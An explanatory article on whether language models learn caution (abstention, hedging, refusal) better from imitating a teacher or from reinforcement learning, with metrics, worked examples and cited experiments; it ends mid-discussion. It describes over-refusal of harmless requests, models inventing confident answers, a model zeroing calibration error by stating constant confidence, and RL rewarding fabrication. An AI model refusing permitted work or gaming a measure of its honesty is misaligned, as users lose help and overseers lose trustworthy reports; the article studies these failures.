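# Whether language models learn caution better by imitating a teacher or by reinforcement

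## Cautious behaviour and the two ways of training it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and then train it further to act as an assistant. This later stage, called post-training, largely determines what the model does when it has no good answer or when someone asks for help with something dangerous.

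Developers have two main ways of teaching a model caution at this stage. In distillation, they train a model, the student, to match the responses or word-by-word probabilities of a more capable model, the teacher. In reinforcement learning (RL), the student writes its own answers, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Either method can produce a student that writes "I don't know". It is harder to establish whether the student writes it at the right moments and still does so on questions unlike those in its training, and this requires some definitions first.

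### Five cautious responses

Abstention means declining to answer a question because it has no answer or because the model does not know the answer. In *AbstentionBench*, a large collection of test questions, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has left out, so a good reply does not state a dose.

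Hedging means answering while expressing doubt, in words or as a stated probability, as in "The bridge opened in 1911, I think, but I'd put that at 60%." Deferral means asking, checking a source, or passing the decision to a person, a tool or a fallback. Asking a dog's owner what the dog weighs and telling the owner to ring the vet are both deferral, but only in the second case does the model give up the task.

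Refusal means declining a request because fulfilling it would be harmful, as when someone wants step-by-step instructions for stealing a car. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. A common example is "how to kill a Python process", a question about stopping a computer program, which appears in the safety test suite *aiXamine* (2025). Other harmless requests are harder to distinguish from harmful ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

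Researchers use these words differently. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention broadly enough to include refusals on grounds of harm. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude safety refusals but count caveats and partial answers as abstention. A published "abstention rate" may therefore include hedges, clarifying questions or safety refusals, and two such rates are comparable only if they cover the same behaviours.

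### Caution about knowledge and caution about requests

A model that refuses to explain car theft may be able to explain it, while a model that abstains lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws roughly this distinction, which matters for training because it determines who can write the correct response in advance.

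Anyone can write the right target for a request for help with car theft, because the right response is the same for nearly every model. A teacher's refusal is therefore a usable target for nearly every student. For a question about who designed the library in some small town, the right response depends on whether the student has the fact, meaning only that it reliably gives the right answer when it has to answer. A student that has the fact should state it, and one that lacks it should abstain. Writing the right target therefore requires first finding out what that student can do.

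Some abstentions, however, suit any student, as refusals do. Wen and colleagues separate three grounds for declining: the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. The dog's dose belongs under the query, because no amount of knowledge supplies the missing weight, so a teacher's abstention is right for any student. The right response depends on the individual student only under the second ground. Refusal also depends a little on knowledge, since a model that has never learned that two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed cannot refuse for that reason.

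Hedging almost always depends on the student, because a stated probability is about the student's own chance of being right. Deferral depends on how likely the student is to be right alone, how good the person or tool being asked is, and the downsides of asking.

### Telling a disposition from its surface form

A model has a disposition towards caution if it is cautious when there is reason to be and not otherwise, across subjects and formats. The surface form of caution is cautious wording or formatting that the model produces whether or not there is reason for it. A model that opens every reply with "I'm not certain, but" has the surface form and may lack the disposition. Three tests help to tell the two apart.

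**Good caution appears only where it is warranted.** On a test of 50 questions that have no answer, a model that always responds "I don't know" scores 50 out of 50, the same as a model with perfect judgement. If the test also includes 50 questions that do have answers, the first model fails all of them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about hallucinations, the false statements that models produce. A model can eliminate them by declining to answer whenever it is not certain, but this makes it practically useless. A test made up entirely of harmless requests has the opposite problem, because a model that complies with everything gets full marks. Cui and colleagues therefore added about 600 toxic prompts to their collection of harmless ones.

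**Caution follows the student's own knowledge.** An experimenter can check this by having the student answer every question several times without the option to abstain, and noting which ones it reliably gets right. When the option returns, the student should abstain on the others. The most informative questions are those where the teacher's and student's knowledge differ. If the student abstains on facts that it has but the teacher lacked, or makes up answers when only the teacher had the fact, it has learned to abstain based on the teacher's knowledge instead of its own.

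The same check applies to hedges. Yona and colleagues observe that uniform hedging gives no information about any particular answer, even if the model's average doubt matches its average error rate. In their view, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This test adds little for refusals, which should depend on the harm in the request, because a two-sided set of prompts already covers that.

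**Caution survives a change of subject and format.** Checking this requires an out-of-distribution test, one whose subjects, formats or tasks are unlike those used in training, because a student with a narrow habit can pass the other two tests. For example, a student might learn to abstain on questions about small towns, where it happens to know little, and do well on any test built from the same kind of question. That habit would not help it with a maths problem that has a number missing, or a medical question in multiple-choice form. *AbstentionBench* shows some of the range of situations that call for abstention, including unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent.

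The wording can legitimately change along with the format. Wen and colleagues list five ways of expressing abstention:

- saying that the model cannot assist
- disputing the question
- giving several perspectives without choosing
- answering cautiously with a disclaimer
- declining for lack of knowledge or certainty

A script that searches for "I don't know" will miss most of these and will count every use of the phrase as caution.

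### The two training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers word for word. When a teacher wrote the answers, it is the simplest form of distillation. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y^*$ of $T$ tokens, training minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to each token of the teacher's answer after the tokens before it. The less likely the student was to write a token, the larger that token's share of the loss. Say the teacher's answer is "I don't know", and the student gives "I" a probability of 0.1 and each of the other two words 0.9. The three terms are then about 2.30, 0.11 and 0.11. Nearly all the pressure lands on the first word, where the student goes either towards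 abstaining or towards an answer.

A single written answer is a stand-in for something richer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, derives this loss as an approximation to matching the teacher's probabilities over all possible answers, a sum too large to compute. Where the developer has access to the teacher's next-token probabilities $q$, the student can match those directly. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write this loss, at one position, as

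$$-\sum_{a \in V} q(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

with $V$ the vocabulary. If the teacher gives 70% to the opening of an abstention and 30% to the opening of an answer, this version passes on the split, whereas one written response shows only one side of it. Neither formula has a term for whether the student could have answered the question.

RL maximises the expected reward over the student's own answers:

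$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right].$$

In words: draw a prompt from the collection $D$, let the student write an answer $y$, score the answer with $R$, and adjust the parameters so that the average score rises. The adjustment follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R(x,y) - b\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

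where $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. Answers that score above the baseline become more likely and answers below it less likely.

In the earlier question about the library, suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. A student that doesn't know the architect responds four times, naming a wrong one three times and abstaining once. The average reward is −0.75, so the abstention scores 0.75 above the baseline and training strengthens it. A student that knows the architect gives three right answers and abstains once. Its average is 0.75, so the abstention scores 0.75 below the baseline and training weakens it. The same scoring rule has opposite effects on the two students' abstentions, without anyone having to establish beforehand what either student knew.

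Reinforcement learning (RL) can teach a student model to abstain only if the student sometimes abstains during training, because RL can strengthen only what the student samples. The reward must also rank an abstention above a wrong answer, and the size of the gap determines how sure the student should be before it answers. The reward can come from a check against a known solution, from a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer), or from a teacher model, in which case RL also depends on the teacher's judgement. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving too far from the starting model, so the result also depends on how cautious that model was.

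### Whose answers, and feedback on what

The two objectives differ in which outputs they train on and in how often they give feedback. Training is on-policy when the student produced the outputs, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere. Feedback may arrive for each token or once for the whole answer. *On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses these two distinctions to classify SFT, RL and a third method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher's probabilities are used to grade every token, usually by reverse KL divergence.

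| | Feedback on each token | Feedback on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers from elsewhere (off-policy)** | SFT on a teacher's answers | Preference training on stored answers |
| **The student's own answers (on-policy)** | On-policy distillation | RL |

The top right cell is an addition to the company's scheme. It holds methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers labelled with the one a judge preferred. When the pairs come from other models, the training is off-policy.

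Imitation and reinforcement each have a drawback. Thinking Machines compares off-policy distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. This mismatch is called exposure bias. For example, a teacher that abstains does so from its first words, so a student that has already written "The library was designed by" is in the middle of a sentence that no such example contains, and SFT has given it no practice in backing out. Thinking Machines compares RL to playing without a coach, where the player learns the result once per game but not which move was bad. Similarly, a low score for a long reply doesn't show which claim needed a hedge.

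SFT and RL are in opposite corners of the table, so if they produce different kinds of caution, the cause could be the source of the answers, how fine-grained the feedback is, or the difference between a teacher's example and a reward. On-policy distillation is a useful comparison because it shares one property with each of them. The term "SFT" refers only to the loss, not to who wrote the answers. In rejection sampling, for example, a student generates many candidates, a reward model selects the best, and the student trains on those with SFT, so the answers come from the student, as in RL.

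### Measuring caution

Suppose a student takes the 100-question test described earlier, with these results:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 questions with an answer** | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| **50 questions without one** | – | 20 | 30 |

Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that fell on questions calling for one, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the student abstained, here 30 of 50, or 60%. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs recall with the over-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained. The student's rate is 10 of 50, or 20%. The model that always abstains has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an over-abstention rate of 100%, so recall alone makes it look ideal.

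"Recall" has two meanings here. Kirichenko and colleagues compute it from the labels on the questions, as above. The formula in Wen and colleagues also counts wrong answers to answerable questions as missed abstentions, which gives 30 of 60, or 50%, for the same student. Their version comes closer to measuring whether the student's caution matches its knowledge, since a student should abstain when it would otherwise answer wrongly. Neither scheme corrects precision in this way. If the student would have wrongly answered eight of the ten questions on which it abstained "unnecessarily", those eight abstentions were good judgement, but they still lower its precision.

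For stated probabilities the usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. To compute ECE, the evaluator sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and takes the weighted average gap between accuracy and confidence, a formula that *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|.$$

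The student above gave 60 answers and got 30 right. Suppose it stated 90% confidence in half of its answers and got 24 of those right (80%), and stated 40% confidence in the other half and got 6 right (20%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE, for which lower is better, is their average, 0.15.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

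$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

The more confident half of the answers averages 0.17 and the other half 0.20, for a score of 0.185. Lower is again better.

Suppose the student now states 50% confidence in every answer. Its ECE falls to zero because exactly half its answers are right, but its confidence no longer helps to identify which answers to trust. Its Brier score rises to 0.25. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can push ECE towards zero just by stating its overall accuracy every time, while the Brier score reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. AUROC measures only the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The student's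 AUROC is 0.80 with its original probabilities and 0.50, no better than chance, with the constant one.

All of these compare confidence with correctness. To find out whether a hedge reflects the student's own state, an evaluator has to compare the wording with the student's internal confidence, estimated for instance from how consistently it repeats the claim. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives a score for a response of $L$ sentences:

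$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|\text{dec}(s_l) - \text{conf}(s_l)\right|,$$

where dec is how decisive sentence $s_l$ sounds to a reader and conf is the model's confidence in it, both between 0 and 1. If a student makes two claims in an equally firm tone (0.9) while its confidence in them is 0.9 and 0.4, it scores 0.75. Softening the second claim to match would bring the score to 1, whether or not the claim is true.

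## Why a teacher's caution fits the teacher's knowledge

A teacher model that abstains well does so on the questions it can't answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on its responses trains the student to abstain on those questions too, even though the student knows different facts. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, described the problem in 2021 for models that copy human demonstrators, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed it in a 2023 talk on truthfulness. Goldberg (2023) restated Schulman's argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and applied it to distillation.

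### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

1. A model gets most of its facts from pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use them.
2. The teacher and the student know different facts.
3. SFT pushes the student towards the teacher's response whether or not the student has the fact behind it.
4. The student generalises, so what it learns on the training questions carries over to new ones.

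If all four hold, the student will invent answers to the kind of question that only the teacher could answer, and will abstain on some questions that only the student could answer.

Schulman's talk, as the technology news site The Decoder reported it, illustrates the first premise. In his account, the pretrained network holds something like a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning teaches a function that reads from the graph. Suppose a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph contains that fact, the student learns to look facts up and report them. Suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the graph lacks the title. The example still trains the student to produce a title, so the student learns to guess even though the training answer is correct.

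Gao's version shows what the loss asks of such a student. Let $h$ be the information that the teacher had and the student lacks. The student's best imitation of the teacher's text $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h),$$

where $P(h)$ is the student's own guess at how likely each value of $h$ is, and $P(x \mid h)$ is what a teacher who knew $h$ would write. Sampling from this sum is equivalent to picking a value of $h$ at random and then writing as if one had observed it. Take the small-town library again, and say the student gives three architects probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The student that minimises the loss names them in those proportions, each time in the flat tone of someone who has checked. It never writes "I don't know", because a teacher who knew the architect wouldn't have. Gao's further worry was that this fails silently, since nothing in the reply marks it as a guess.

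The problem can arise even when the student lacks no facts. Gao also considers a student that has a calculator but is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator. The student will use the calculator as rarely as the demonstrator does, which is too rarely given its weaker arithmetic.

On the fourth premise, Goldberg points out that a student could memorise each question with its answer, which would be harmless but not very useful. Developers want the student to generalise, and in these cases the habit that generalises is making things up. Goldberg restricts the argument to questions the model must answer from its own knowledge, so it doesn't cover summarising or translating a text the user supplies, or writing a story.

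Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, using the same method as a model called Alpaca, would learn to make things up more often. Goldberg added that the student can also make the reverse error, abstaining on a question it could answer because the teacher didn't know the answer. Both still saw some use for imitation in teaching caution. Schulman proposed using it to teach the behaviours themselves, such as expressing doubt or challenging a false premise, and then using reinforcement learning (RL) to teach when they are appropriate.

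### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a teacher knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and its student knows 50, 45 of which the teacher also knows. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention 0.

| Who knows the answer | Questions | Student copies the teacher's pattern | Student follows its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 45 right | 45 right |
| Only the teacher | 35 | 35 inventions | 35 abstentions |
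| Only the student | 5 | 5 needless abstentions | 5 right |
| Neither | 15 | 15 abstentions | 15 abstentions |
| **Score** | | **10** | **50** |

A student with no caution would get 50 questions right and 50 wrong, for a score of 0, so the copied caution adds 10 points out of a possible 50. Of the student's 20 abstentions, 15 (75%) fall on questions it would have got wrong, but those 15 are only 30% of the 50 questions it would have got wrong.

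A teacher that knows less would do less damage here. If it knew only 30 answers, all of them among the student's 50, the copying student would give 30 right answers, abstain needlessly on 20 questions and invent nothing, for a score of 30. Most of the loss in the table comes from the teacher's extra knowledge. (The example counts every invention as wrong, and in practice some guesses are lucky.)

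### The imitation gap

The same problem occurs in robotics and game playing, where developers often train an agent to copy a teacher that can see more than the agent, such as a route planner with a complete map. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "imitation gap" for the resulting difference between the teacher's behaviour and the agent's.

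One illustration is a lighthouse game on a line of squares numbered from $-N$ to $N$. The agent starts in the middle, and the goal is at the left or right end with equal chance. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it. The student sees only nearby squares, so its best plan is to pick a direction, walk until that end comes into view, and turn back if the goal isn't there. The teacher never demonstrates this search because it doesn't need to. To the student, the teacher seems to go left half the time and right half the time for no visible reason. A student that imitates the teacher perfectly steps left or right at random until it drifts within sight of an end.

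On a line from −10 to 10, a student that can see one square away reaches the goal in 19 steps on average if it searches sensibly. The imitator averages 91 steps because it takes an average of 81 to get within sight of an end, while a direct walk takes nine.

Weihs and colleagues prove the general result. If the student observes $o = f(s)$ when the true situation is $s$, the best imitation is

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s) \mid f(s) = o\right],$$

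the average of what the teacher does in all the situations that look alike to the student. This is Gao's sum in different notation. It also covers teachers with privileged context, from whom, as *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) puts it, the student learns certainty without the evidence.

The harm can be much greater than some wasted steps. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) adapts a classic puzzle with two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 points and the other a tiger that takes away 100. Listening at the doors takes away 1 point and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. The teacher already knows, so it never listens. A student that copies it opens a door at random and averages −45 points, while one that listens first gets 9 (leaving aside the usual discount on later rewards). Similarly, a language model won't see its teacher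 search the web, ask the user or zoom in on a picture if the teacher already knows the answer.

Adding RL after imitation doesn't always fix the problem. In another game from Weihs and colleagues, one of four doors gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code, which the student would have to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every round. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. A student that imitates the teacher can't tell which door that is, so it picks among those three at random, averages about −0.67 and never tries the code. RL then has to undo that habit before the student can find the code, so imitation followed by RL does worse than RL alone.

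Abstention, like the coded door, is a safe option with a modest payoff that a knowledgeable teacher rarely takes. A student can find "I don't know" by chance far more easily than a long code, but if it never writes "I don't know", RL has no such answers to reinforce. Goldberg therefore suggests starting with some supervised examples of it.

The comparison is inexact in one respect, because the goal in the lighthouse game moves and the student could not learn its location from any amount of training. A library's architect stays the same, so a student could learn the name.

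### Whether fine-tuning supplies the missing facts

One reply to Goldberg's essay made this objection. It argued that Schulman's account might fit training that adjusts only the last few layers of a network, but that developers usually update the whole network, or use methods that reach most of it, and so update the stored facts too. If the student learns the fact along with the answer, the training hasn't taught it to lie.

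Experiments support half of this. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those consistent with what it already knew. As it learned the new facts, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 questions it reliably answered and 8,000 it never got right. The model learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on other facts it had known before fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. Training on the familiar questions alone caused no such fall.

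Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts do this damage by overwriting old ones that the network stores in a similar way. If the model were instead learning a general habit of guessing, any unknown facts in the training data should do it. To test this, they invented places and assigned them to countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, and the identifiers by at most 4. With 10,000, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 points to 10.3 as the names became more realistic.

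This is good evidence against Schulman's explanation, but only for one type of error. Kaplan and colleagues count as hallucinations only wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, whereas Schulman's argument is mostly about questions it could never answer. A fine-tuned student may well make both kinds of mistake, and the remedies differ. Penalising the model for drifting from its earlier output probabilities cut the loss of old facts to about 2 points while still letting it learn the new ones, but this doesn't teach a student to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

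### The InstructGPT result

Another reply to Goldberg cited OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the models trained only with SFT made things up less often than those then trained with RL. This seems the opposite of what Schulman's argument predicts.

However, the measure covers "closed-domain" tasks such as summarisation, where the user supplies the text and a hallucination is a claim the text doesn't contain. Goldberg had left those tasks out of the argument. A further reply noted that the published chart pools models of different sizes, and that SFT had the advantage only among the largest.

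The same paper also reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat popular myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. With a standard prompt, the largest SFT model answered truthfully 51.5% of the time, and the two RL versions 75.5% and 71.2%. Among the smallest models, one RL version did slightly worse than SFT. When the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the better of the two large RL models answered truthfully 94.4% of the time. But the share of its answers that were both true and informative fell from 75.2% to 58.8%, so more than a third of its replies were true but uninformative.

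The InstructGPT results fit the argument better than the summarisation results do, but they support it only weakly and don't settle the matter for either side. A model that repeats a myth has usually learned it from the web, which is a different problem from not knowing the fact. The RL models also had the same training as the SFT models, plus further training on human preferences.

### A direct test with a larger teacher

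Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, ran an experiment similar to the 100-question example. They gave a large set of trivia questions to their student, LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. For the training targets, they kept the correct answer to each question it got right and put "I don't know" for the ones it got wrong. They built a second training set in the same way using the 13-billion-parameter version's answers, then trained the student on each set. The table gives the results on 17,524 new questions, averaged over one to five passes through the training data.

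| Source of the training labels | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own results | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| The larger model's results | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

As predicted, training on the larger model's labels made the student invent more answers, and its wrong answers more than doubled. The student also gave about 790 more right answers, almost exactly as many as the extra wrong ones, so the two students score about the same under the scoring rule from the 100-question example.

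Wee and Baghdadi read this as confirming the hypothesis. It does confirm the direction of the effect, but the loss from copying is much smaller than in the example, where it was 40 points out of 50. One likely reason is that the two models are closely related and know much the same things. Another is that Wee and Baghdadi gave each model only one attempt per question, so the student's own labels probably put "I don't know" on some facts that it would have produced on a second try. Labels from the student are still better wherever a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as in medicine.

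### What training attaches to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain in more detail what a student does with a question beyond its knowledge. During training, it can lower its loss on familiar questions by using what it knows. On unfamiliar ones it has nothing to use, so the best it can do is find one response that suits them all on average:

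$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". Their hypothesis is that the student falls back on it whenever it meets an unfamiliar question later.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 2 7B on four-option exam questions, choosing the training set so that the correct answer to unfamiliar questions was always B or C. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the correct option. As the questions grew less familiar, its answers drifted towards an even split between B and C.

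They then used SFT to train three students on trivia questions. The first saw the true answer to every question, and it made up answers to unfamiliar test questions. The second saw "I don't know" in place of the answer on questions that the base model usually got wrong, and it learned to abstain as questions became less familiar. The third saw the same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random, and it abstained about equally often on all questions. The second student's abstention followed its knowledge because of which questions had the label, not how many did.

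RL on the student's own answers gave a similar pattern to SFT, with just as much guessing when the reward favoured it. Kang and colleagues rewarded a right answer with 2 and a wrong one with −3. When an abstention also earned −3, the student guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when it earned 0, the student abstained. A blind guess on a four-option question earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0.

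These results make the prediction for a copying student more precise. In the 100-question example, 50 questions are unfamiliar to the student, and the teacher answered 35 of them and abstained on 15. The student therefore invents an answer to 70% of unfamiliar questions and abstains on 30%, without needing to work out which facts the teacher knew. On a fresh set of similar questions, it would invent about 35 answers, as in the table. The student does learn some caution, since it abstains more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, but the teacher's extra knowledge weakens that caution.

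Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same sources as the training questions, so these experiments can't show whether the caution would carry over to other subjects or formats. They also say that their account fits wholly unfamiliar questions best and that partly familiar ones need further study.

### Labels built from the student's own failures

Imitation can therefore teach a student to abstain when it should, if developers first find out what the student knows and write the training targets to match. R-Tuning, a method described in *KARL* (2026), does this by sampling several answers to each question and relabelling the uncertain ones with "I don't know". Because every model has different gaps in its knowledge, developers have to rebuild these labels for each new student, so copying a ready-made teacher loses much of its convenience.

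Teaching a model to abstain may not require an answer key. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes labels based on the probabilities a model gives to its own words, with abstention as the target when these are low. Tests on six models found no detectable difference between students trained this way and students whose labels came from checking answers against the truth. Training a model on the same hard questions without teaching it to abstain didn't reduce hallucination, so the extra practice can't explain the benefit. The method fails when a model is confidently wrong, because its probabilities are then high.

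Hedges need the same treatment, since a teacher's "90% sure" may be far too high for the student. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives two reasons why the mismatch can grow when a model acts over many steps. First, the student's small errors accumulate and lead it into situations the teacher rarely encounters. Second, a confidence estimate fitted to the teacher is too optimistic wherever the teacher would succeed but the student would fail. Whether calibration carries over to smaller agents is still largely untested.

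### When the reward model lacks the facts

Relabelling works for short answers. A biography is harder to relabel because the student may know the subject's profession but not the year of birth, in which case the right target includes the profession and omits the year. Writing such targets for every student would take a lot of work. Kang and colleagues therefore used RL for long answers, with a reward model to judge the facts in each one, but found the same knowledge mismatch in the reward model.

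A reward model also defaults to a guess when it can't tell whether a claim is true. Kang and colleagues trained one on texts by GPT-3.5, a more knowledgeable model. Many of those texts received high scores for true statements that the reward model couldn't verify, so it learned to score unfamiliar claims highly. RL with such a reward model can reward a language model for making things up.

Their alternative was a "conservative" reward model, trained on texts written by the same base model it was built on. An automatic fact-checker scored both sets of texts, giving 2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Where the base model lacked the facts, it mostly wrote falsehoods, which earned low scores, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The table shows the share of true facts in the students' answers.

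| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two RL students made about the same number of true statements, but the one trained with the conservative reward model made far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT student made up a small yellow dog and its owner. The student trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets.

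On plots, changing the reward model's training data raised the share of true facts by 26 points, while moving from SFT to RL with the standard reward model raised it by 9. Even those 9 points may not be due to RL, because the SFT student trained on reference texts full of details outside its knowledge. Kang and colleagues did not try SFT on long answers trimmed to fit that knowledge.

### What the argument predicts for refusals

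A request for help stealing a car is like a lighthouse game in which teacher and student can both see the goal. If the argument is right, imitation should pass on refusals much more reliably than abstentions, and rebuilding the labels for each student should help little with refusals.

The exceptions should be requests whose harm takes knowledge to recognise. Suppose the teacher refuses a question because it mentions a poison by an obscure trade name that the student has never met. The student sees only a refused question about an unfamiliar product. If it behaves as Kang and colleagues found with trivia, it will treat other unfamiliar products the way the teacher usually treated them in the training data. It will turn away harmless questions about obscure products if the teacher mostly refused, or help with some dangerous ones if the teacher mostly answered.

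If a student model has learned what a Python process is and still refuses to help kill one, knowledge mismatch can't explain the over-refusal. It must have another cause, such as the wording and selection of the examples the student copied.

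## What a student learns from copied refusals and abstentions

When ChatGPT was new, developers of small open models often fine-tuned them on its answers, taken from the many conversations users had posted online. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied what such models learn in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, training LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on a broad mix of these conversations. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

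The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and an imitator 81%. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to be authoritative in tone, compared with 98% of the imitator's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, imitation lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Narrower imitation, using 6,000 questions and answers resembling the test, instead raised the model's score to 27%.

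The knowledge-mismatch argument predicts that students will adopt a firmer tone without the facts to back it. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) also find overconfident hallucinations in distilled students, and they consider the gap between teacher and student the most fundamental cause.

Models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its caution as well as its style. They produced less toxic text than the base models on a standard test, and Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the imitators learning to refuse as ChatGPT does. The base models had no safety training, so any habit of refusing was a gain. However, a toxicity score doesn't measure whether an imitator refuses the right requests.

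### Copying a safer model's refusals

Most student models now have safety training before they are distilled from a teacher. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether copying a safer model makes such students even safer. Their teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, complied with 3.1% of the harmful requests in their test.

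They collected o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages and trained three students on those responses with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows the share of 3,150 new harmful requests that each student complied with, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Student | Before training | After copying all responses | After copying plain refusals only |
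|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Copying everything made Gemma and Qwen less safe. Llama's change was not statistically significant, though it gave fewer safe responses and more garbled or irrelevant ones. Gemma's result held up in repeated training runs (19.7% on average) and when all of its weights were trained instead of using LoRA (19.8%). Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

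This is surprising if refusals are easy to imitate, as the knowledge-mismatch argument suggests. Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations: borderline responses in the training data, flaws in the teacher, and forgetting. They think these problems make one another worse.

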